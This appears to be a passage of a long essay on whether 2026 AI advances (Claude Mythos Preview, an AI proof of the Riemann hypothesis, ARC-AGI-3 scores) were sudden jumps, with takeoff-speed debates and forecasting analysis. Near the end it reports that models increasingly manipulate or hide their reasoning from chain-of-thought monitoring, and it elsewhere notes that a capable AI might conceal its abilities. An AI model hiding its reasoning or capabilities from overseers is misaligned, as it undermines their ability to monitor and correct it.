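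Between 2024 and 2026, the main obstacle seems to have moved from seeing the screen to keeping track of a long job and the user's wishes. More reasoning helps only up to a point. *OSWorld 2.0* varied how much the models reasoned, and even at the highest settings they scored far below their results on the original benchmark. This is a partial ablation, because it changes only the amount of reasoning. None of these studies compares all eight combinations of visual input, reasoning training and instruction training, with equal practice at using a computer, so none can measure how the three interact. The 2024 comparison between screenshots and text descriptions is still the most direct test of what visual input adds, but it used models that could barely do the tasks.

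## Do the most striking abilities of 2026 amount to new categories?

Agents learned to operate computers over two years, in steps that researchers could follow. Three other abilities came faster. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software vulnerabilities on its own. By November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, had also risen from under 1% to 79% by then.

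All three abilities pass the simplest of the four tests for a new category, because models went from almost never succeeding on some benchmark to succeeding most of the time. Nobody has shown that any of the three passes the test of depending on new internal representations. They differ on the other two tests, which are whether the ability crossed a practical threshold and whether anyone could have predicted it from its parts.

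### How far ahead of its trend was Mythos Preview?

Until April 2026, the best Claude models' scores had risen in nearly a straight line on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic found Mythos Preview above that line and fitted two straight segments to the scores to measure the change. It repeated the fit with the break at each of the three previous models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest results.

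| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The higher ratio depends on two models released only two months apart. An error of three points in one score would therefore change the slope by about 18 points a year. If Anthropic had waited another two months to announce the same model, the later slope would have been about half as steep.

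The distance above the old line is a steadier measure. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the line through the earlier models rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sits about 5.8 points above it. Its lead was therefore

5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

The lead is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to test such a strong model. Anthropic later gave the score a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8, which would put the lead between about three months and nearly nine. It also warned that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

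Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead. Opus 4.8 was on the old line. Mythos 5, released in June, was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a rate of 13.8 points a year, which is almost exactly the old rate. Mythos 5.1, released in September, gained 2.5 points over Mythos 5, or about 11 points a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model concludes that the jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

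This is close to a pure level jump. But the gains between these later models are smaller than the error in each score, so a moderate change in slope could easily go undetected. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed also draws on unreleased Anthropic models.

### What changed in Mythos Preview

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. It won't publish the details, which it considers sensitive, so outsiders can't check this. Staff claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, but when Anthropic looked into these claims, it found that the contributions were smaller than they had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

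Size may explain much of the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than Opus. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a newsletter article, attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its size and cites Opus 4.7's return to the trend line as support. A general improvement in training should have lifted the Opus models too, unless Anthropic had not yet applied it to them. Size and human research are compatible explanations, since researchers have to work out how to train a larger model well.

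The gap between the two tiers also varied a lot by task. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make the training of a small language model run faster. When Anthropic repeated the test on the same hardware, the speedup was 31-fold for Opus 4.6, 51-fold for Opus 4.7 and 61-fold for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 therefore made two thirds of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview without the larger size, but its results on security were very different.

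### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Anthropic compared four models on several security tests. In one, the models had to find a known flaw in open-source software from a general description. In another, they were given known crashes in the Firefox browser and tried to turn them into a working attack on a test version that lacked some of the usual defences. Partial success earned half credit.

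| Model | Known flaws found again | Firefox: at least half credit | Firefox: full success | Full successes as a share of half credit or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 35% | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 69% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | 87% | 71% | 82% |

The columns for finding flaws and for half credit rise fairly smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but the column for full success does not. Mythos Preview was about eight times as likely as Opus 4.8 to succeed completely, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, even in log-odds. The last column shows that Opus 4.8 usually got part of the way and then failed to finish, while Mythos Preview usually finished. Opus 4.8 seems to have lacked the last component of the ability, like the image generator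 before it learned colour.

The table lists the models by strength, not release date. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview, so someone following the releases would have seen the success rate go from about zero to 71% and only later the values in between. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately reduced Opus 4.7's security ability during training, so it is also a poor guide to what an ordinary model of its size could do.

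Earlier models had shown traces of the ability. Opus 4.6 had discovered the crashes that the Firefox test starts from, and Sonnet 4.6 got part of the way in 9% of its attempts. Sonnet had no full successes in 250 attempts, but that does not prove it was completely unable to succeed.

Tests outside Anthropic suggest more moderate progress. *How good is Mythos?* says that results on narrower security tasks are compatible with Mythos Preview being on trend or several months ahead. It also reports that the model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack designed by Britain's AI Security Institute, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. Small gains in reliability at each step compound over 32 steps, so completing the attack need not reflect a large jump in capability.

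The ability to find serious vulnerabilities probably crossed a practical threshold. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson finds that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given selected partners early access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a larger effort to look for flaws, but that effort could hardly have succeeded without a model that was good at finding them.

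The case for a new kind of ability is weaker on the other tests. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen novel offensive capability even from Mythos 5.1, which is at least as strong at security as Mythos 5. That gives no reason to assume new internal representations, though it doesn't rule them out, since a network could reach familiar results in a new way.

How predictable full success was depends on what the forecaster measured. A forecaster who saw scores for partial success rising could infer that full success might follow, but could tell little about when. One who tracked only full success before April would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

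### FrontierMath before the proofs

In mathematics, scores on a public benchmark rose before the famous results arrived. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

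Steady progress could have produced the rise of more than 90 points in 14 months. If the log-odds of a correct answer had risen at a constant rate between those two scores, models would have passed 50% in early 2026 and gone from 10% to 90% in about nine months. The problems cover a fairly narrow range of difficulty, so a steadily improving model soon goes from failing most of them to solving most of them. The two scores alone cannot show whether progress followed this path or came in one or two large steps.

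The benchmark also stopped being useful just before the most interesting results. Once a model can solve nearly every Tier 4 problem, the benchmark cannot distinguish between a model that is barely good enough to do so and one that is far better. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived two months later, the benchmark therefore could not measure how far ahead of the trend it was.

### Is proving an open problem different in kind?

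The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

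Other major results came out within weeks of it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. Since two companies had such proofs, the ability is unlikely to have come from one lucky training run or one company's secret method.

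An open problem is harder than a benchmark question in ways that a percentage score does not capture. Whoever writes a benchmark question already has an answer, so the solver knows that existing methods are enough. Nobody knows whether they are enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis. A model can also get credit on a benchmark for a correct final answer reached through flawed reasoning, whereas a single gap invalidates a proof.

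These differences don't necessarily require a different kind of thinking. Proofs are long chains of steps, so a slightly more reliable model might prove a famous theorem with the same skills it uses on benchmark problems. Anthropic's models were already handling very long proofs eleven days before the Riemann proof, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was published. It reports that the new model took 30 hours to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, and that it solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

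The successful proofs don't show that AI can reliably settle open problems, because an automatic checker can discard any number of failed attempts. Estimating a success rate would require knowing how many problems the companies tried and how much computing power they used on the failures. AI has passed the reliability test for FrontierMath problems but not yet for famous open problems.

It has clearly passed the practical test, because mathematicians can now build on the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, regardless of how many attempts failed first.

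### What the mathematicians contributed

People played different parts in the recent results. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until late in the work, when, by Alpöge's own account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Carlo Pagano guided a team of Google DeepMind's agents to a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026).

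In October, an Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened its proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the model also found the argument for that problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

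To separate the contributions properly, researchers would need to compare mathematicians alone, the model alone and the two together. On the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians alone had failed for 167 years before Alpöge and Claude succeeded together. Nobody has reported what the same model does without Alpöge's guidance. The invariant subspace result suggests that for some problems a model needs little help with the main argument, though researchers still choose which problems to work on.

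The proofs may eventually offer some evidence about new representations, because mathematicians can study the ideas in them. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed a 76,000-line version posted five days after the original. That version is more than 200 times shorter, so most of the original was not essential to the argument. A few compact ideas that also settle other problems would come close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by emergent intelligence. Even then, someone would have to establish which ideas came from Alpöge, and finding a new idea in a proof does not show how the network represents it.

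The answer is similarly mixed on whether these abilities were predictable. By September 2026, the FrontierMath scores made it reasonable to expect AI to solve some open problems soon, but nobody could have predicted from them that the Riemann hypothesis would be among the first.

### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1% in March.

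Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

AI Impacts' method cannot measure the size of this jump because it requires at least two earlier data points, and ARC-AGI-3 was new. A rough comparison is possible with its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that benchmark in May 2025. About 18 months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Measured in log-odds, the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose at least twice as fast.

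The difference may come from the tests rather than the models, if the games are more similar in difficulty than the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were. Scores were also bound to start near zero, because the benchmark was made of tasks that people could do and models at the time could not. Any later success on such a benchmark will look like something new. The success is still real, but a rise from zero is for that reason weaker evidence of a break in progress.

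### What the test setup contributes

A setup is the program that connects a model to the game. It determines how the model sees each position, how much of its earlier play it can review, and what tools it can use. The adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, so at least some of its failures on the standard setup were not due to an inability to work out the games.

How much the setup would have helped an earlier model is harder to say. The table shows what a proper comparison would need.

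| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in March 2026 | under 1% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The rise in scores on the standard setup shows that the models themselves improved a great deal, but not how much of the ability the March models already had. Telling that would require their score on a suitable setup, which is missing. A score of 60% would mean that they already had much of the ability and the standard setup had hidden it. A score near zero would mean that the later models had learned something the earlier ones lacked.

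The setup also affects which company seems to be ahead. Fable 5.2 leads by nearly nine points on the standard setup, but the only perfect score comes from a setup adapted for its rival. Fable 5.2 might also do better on a setup adapted for it.

By success rates, ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest new category of the three, since the best score rose from under 1% to 79% with the same setup. But these games have no practical use in themselves. They matter if the same ability helps a model in other unfamiliar situations, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, and as of July saw little evidence that they learned from experience. That test is somewhat different, since it measures improvement across repeated attempts, and it came before the November models. Running those models on it would be a cheap way to check whether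 the ability carries over.

Winning an unfamiliar game probably requires forming an internal model of its rules, so ARC-AGI-3 is a promising place to look for new representations. The score alone can't reveal them, because a model could keep track of the rules by writing them down as it plays, using language skills it already had in March.

### The same models on work that is harder to check

All three successes came on tasks that could be checked automatically. An attack either works or fails, Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and the game program keeps score. The same family of models was less impressive where success depended more on judgement. In one case Anthropic describes, a user twice asked Mythos Preview to check the facts in a technical tutorial it had written, and still found errors. Only one of 18 staff members who answered a survey thought the model could already replace an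 entry-level researcher or engineer.

METR noticed the same pattern in Mythos 5.1. The model did especially well at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task where every attempt can be timed. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on an open-ended research report and a test of conceptual arguments, the two tasks in METR's assessment that required the most judgement. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the model specifically for tasks like the one it did best on.

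Training probably explains part of this pattern, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can reward correct answers. Measurement may also explain some of it, because an improvement in judgement would be harder to see on a chart. People disagree about what counts as a good research decision, and graders rarely give a simple pass or fail.

Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to everyday research with an internal test called CoBench. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5 had a higher AECI score than Mythos Preview but did somewhat worse on CoBench. Mythos 5.1 also did slightly worse on CoBench than the smaller Opus 5, despite its higher AECI score.

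## What does each view predict, and how have the predictions fared?

People argued about sudden gains in AI long before these models existed. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, in blog posts that later became a book. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, or a few years at most. Hanson expected a change more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his position as many people improving many technologies over decades, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single moment when the change happened.

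### Yudkowsky's case for sudden gains

Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he calls human brains effectively discontinuous with chimpanzee brains, although the two species share 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago. He guesses that as our ancestors got better at modelling each other, they also got better at modelling themselves, which led to further improvements. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

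He also argues from thresholds. A nuclear chain reaction depends on how many further atoms each splitting atom causes to split, on average. If that number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about a 22,000th of its size in 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. A small, smooth increase of 0.2% therefore has an enormous effect.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can usually find some quantity that changed smoothly before a breakthrough, but he denies that this helps anyone predict the breakthrough at the time. Breakthroughs have precursors that use most of the same ideas but may have almost none of the impact. For example, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency handled even a tenth as many transactions.

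Readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* raised good objections. One pointed out that without numbers, he could not say that the change might take an hour or a day but not six months. Another thought people might get years or decades of warning if an AI first had to be able to rewrite an AI textbook.

### Christiano's economic test

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the gradualist view more precise by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require annual growth of 19%. AI Impacts notes that Christiano's "slow" takeoff could be "moderate" in the terms of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had used "slow" for a change lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years.

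Christiano argues that before anyone can build a remarkable machine, someone can build a slightly worse one that will be nearly as valuable. He thinks history mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, he argues, so a small change could produce abilities that had never been selected for. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects them to find the easy improvements early. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

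When the two men argued in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that AI's abilities might not show up in the economy. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology worked, and a capable AI might hide what it could do.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that the test could also fail even if AI improved smoothly and nobody held it back. Suppose AI's output grows tenfold every year, about as fast as Anthropic's revenue has grown, while the rest of the economy stays at 100 units.

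| Year | Output from AI | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 105 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 | 500 | 600 |

Total output quadruples in the last year, after growing by only half in all the years before. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although the growth rate of AI never changed. A fast takeoff in the economy would therefore not prove that capability had jumped.

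### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement that events would settle soon. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, and 4% that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put gold at 16% or more. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8%, similar to Christiano's.

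AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. None of those systems solved problem six, the hardest that year, so Christiano's more confident forecast did better than his main one.

Christiano had worked out in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so the win was log₂(16 ÷ 8), or one bit, of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. Based on this result alone, someone who had trusted both equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano later thought even that was too strong, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

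He also expected the result to provide little evidence about whether trends continue, because theorem proving had no real trend to extrapolate and companies had invested little in it. That made it a poor test of his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Still, he said a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from perhaps 30% to 50%.

That seems like a large change given what happened. Going from silver one year to gold the next is not much of a jump. Both men had thought gold unlikely, so the result is evidence that AI was improving at mathematics faster than either expected. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was abrupt.

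### Forecasting with and without trend breaks

A gradualist fits a curve to past results on a chosen measure and extends it, with a margin of error based on how far those results strayed from the curve. Someone who expects jumps may start from the same curve but assigns more probability to breaks in it, and looks for thresholds where a small improvement would have large effects.

Suppose the two forecasters predict the time horizon a year ahead. The horizon is now 12 hours and has been doubling every three months, so it would reach 192 hours if the trend continued. The gradualist is 90% sure that the result will fall between 96 and 384 hours, while the other forecaster is only 70% sure. The gradualist scores about 0.4 bits more than the other if the result falls in that range, and about 1.6 bits less if it doesn't. In the long run, the less confident forecaster scores better if results fall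 outside the range more than about one time in five. Neither one surprise nor a few years without one would be enough to show which method is better.

But even if the wide forecast is well calibrated, it may give a developer or a government little idea of what to prepare for.

### An 87-hour forecast

The jump in Anthropic's index at Claude Mythos Preview gave forecasters a chance to test an extrapolation quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into a time horizon. The steepest estimate had the index rising 4.28 times as fast as before. If the horizon had sped up equally, it would double every 0.7 months instead of every three. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview came two months later, so

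12 hours × 2^(2 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 87 hours

METR then tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long.

The forecast of 87 hours falls outside the interval, which is evidence against it. But no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the interval's upper limit of 55 hours is partly an extrapolation. The version METR tested may also have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced. The interval is also wide enough to include some much less dramatic forecasts.

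| Method | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| Old trend, doubling every three months | 19 hours |
| Seven index points, converted at the old rate | 41 hours |
| Index slope of 4.28 times the old one | 87 hours |

The middle row is a fairer conversion of the jump. A slope 4.28 times as steep implies a gain of about 11 index points in two months, but the essay's estimate from Anthropic's charts is only seven or eight. At the old rates of 15.7 points and four doublings a year, seven points correspond to 1.8 doublings. Todd reached a similar forecast of about 40 hours, using the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results. METR's interval is too wide to distinguish 19 hours from 41, so it doesn't show whether the horizon jumped.

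The horizon at an 80% success rate is more informative, because METR has many more tasks of the relevant length. Todd called it a key thing to watch and expected about six hours. METR measured three hours and six minutes for Mythos Preview, up from an hour and ten minutes for Opus 4.6. That is 1.4 doublings in two months, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 on the earlier trend. On this measure, Mythos Preview was roughly two to four months ahead of the trend, a much smaller jump in level than the 87-hour forecast implied.

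So METR's results are strong evidence against a fourfold acceleration in time horizons, but not against a jump. The essay also considered the possibility that the horizon would keep doubling every month, reaching about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. Its author thought an outlier more likely, and the later models returned to roughly the old rate on Anthropic's index, which supports that guess.

### Predicting a score and predicting an ability

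A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score correctly may still not know what the model will be able to do. Even predicting the score from pretraining loss is hard. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues explained why for multiple-choice tests. As models grow, the probability they give to the correct answer rises fairly predictably, but the score depends on whether that probability is higher than the probabilities they give to the particular wrong answers listed.

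Suppose that, out of everything it could write, a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and a tempting wrong answer 0.8%, while a larger model gives them 3% and 4%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability. Forecasting its accuracy therefore also requires forecasting the probability it gives each wrong option, and nobody has nearly as good a formula for that.

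Later methods predict better over small increases in scale. In 2024, Bhagia and colleagues trained a series of small models, used them to predict a larger model's loss on each task, and then predicted its accuracy from that loss. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. Snell and colleagues, also in 2024, gave small models extra training on a task so that the ability would appear at a smaller scale. In some cases they could then predict whether it would appear in models that used up to four times as much computing power. Both methods need an existing test, so they can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

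Readers can also use Pachocki's series of OpenAI's pretraining losses to consider what future models might be able to do, by matching each level of loss to a model whose abilities they know. The matches are not very stable. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5's was close to GPT-4.5's, although the later model in each pair had much better post-training.

Yudkowsky objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A commenter in an online discussion of the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues had made much the same complaint, saying they had no idea what loss a model would need to reorganise a large codebase by itself.

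The objection seems right, and it matters more for anticipating new abilities than for measuring progress. Loss can show that models are improving, and perhaps that they are improving faster, but not which ability will come next. This does not mean that abilities arrive suddenly. For example, someone who tracked partial success at finding software flaws could have had some warning that a pretraining curve would not have given.

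Forecasters can also predict abilities directly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews one attempt, which covered game playing, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. For each area, the forecaster named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Solving the hardest Olympiad problem of 2026 was one of the tasks given about an 80% chance. Such forecasts rely more on judgement than on extrapolating a curve, but anyone can understand what they predict.

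### Did forecasters miss jumps, or extrapolate too timidly?

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

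| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

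"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of security skills. Todd also agrees that most people were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far.

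Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. The first was caution about a speedup that had already happened. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether this would last, and often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. The second mistake was to think in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% look like a rise from 10% to 12%. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

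If Todd is right, bolder extrapolation would have fixed most of the misses. FrontierMath offers a check, but the result depends on where the trend starts. Epoch AI lists the best score before 2025 as 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 is included. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have drawn a straight line in log-odds through one of those scores and the latest score, 40.7%. The line from 2% would have reached 91% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But the line from 24% would have reached only 55%, so the actual result would look like a sharp acceleration. Both trends are very weak because each rests on only two points.

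Forecasts about open mathematical problems were wrong in a different way. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd credits AI with solving one of the seven prize problems in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected original insight to be much harder for AI than difficult questions with known answers.

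That expectation was a belief in a threshold, and it led to a forecast of progress that was too slow. Thresholds are usually part of the argument for sudden progress, but a forecaster who believes in one can just as easily assume that AI is still far below it. A gradualist who extrapolated the benchmark scores would have done better here, if they also believed those scores were relevant to open problems.

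Todd's explanation mostly holds for the benchmarks. Most of the misses seem to have happened because people didn't quite believe a trend that had recently become steeper. This only partly supports gradualism, because the steeper trend was itself a break from the old one. A gradualist who had extended the trend from before April 2024 would have been further off than Todd.

### How AI research could make a smooth trend rapid

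Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes how this might begin, with a programming tool that does 1% of the work of building the next system. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and one that can do everything people do could take on all of it. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed,

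speed of research = 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share of the work)

If AI did 50% of the research work, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. AI's share could therefore rise steadily and research speed would still increase sharply as the share approached 100%.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers don't get more of it automatically. A simple way to allow for this is

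speed of progress = (researchers' productivity)^*a*

where *a* is below 1. Anthropic's staff estimated in an informal poll that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the true figure was nearer 1.6. Todd converts that into progress about 1.2 times as fast, which implies an *a* of about 0.39. Anthropic was more pessimistic about the conversion. It thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the reported gain in productivity, which implies an *a* of about 0.19.

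| Researchers' productivity | Progress if *a* = 0.39 | Progress if *a* = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 40 times | 4.2 times | 2.0 times |

The disagreement about *a* therefore matters about as much as the disagreement about productivity. Nobody has measured it well.

A rapid takeoff requires each gain in capability to speed up the next. If the first step of progress takes a year, and each step speeds up research enough for the next to take 20% less time, the first five steps take 3.4 years, the next five take 1.1, and all the steps after that would fit into about six months. In practice, something such as chips or electricity would run short first. But if each step also needs 25% more research than the last, the two effects cancel and every step takes a year. Progress would accelerate if the research needed grew by slightly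 less than that, and slow down if it grew by slightly more. Yudkowsky's reactor has the same kind of threshold, with smooth change on one side and runaway growth on the other.

Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so people should see a moderate acceleration first. METR's finding that Anthropic has probably doubled its pace, mostly with AI's help, fits this prediction. Yudkowsky doubted that the mediocre stage would last, though he never denied that it would come. He suggested in 2021 that it might begin only a month before the great one.

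## How should developers act if progress is gradual, and if it is not?

Developers have to decide how to test and release their models without knowing whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. They can learn most of what they need from experience if each model resembles the last, but they have to decide more in advance if a new model might not.

### Learning from each release

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do whatever people can, to arrive in one decisive moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. By March 2025, when it published *How we think about safety and alignment*, it instead saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

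On the older view that progress would be discontinuous, developers could learn little about the decisive system from the systems they had, so they could only practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it at first held back for fear of misuse. If progress is gradual, developers can learn most about the next system from the current one. OpenAI therefore releases models in steps, studies how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next model, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Releasing models in steps also gives everyone else time to adapt.

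Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. If this holds, developers can test their safety methods on each new model and find their mistakes as they go, and the methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable AI. DeepMind adds that developers still need foresight.

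Even a gradual rise in capability can make a safeguard less reliable. OpenAI checks its reasoning models largely by reading the reasoning they write out, and since o1-preview it has tried not to train on that reasoning directly, so that models have no incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. None of these changes required a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI noticed the decline because it kept measuring, which is part of iterative deployment, but it does not yet have a replacement it can fully trust.

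### Preparing for a jump

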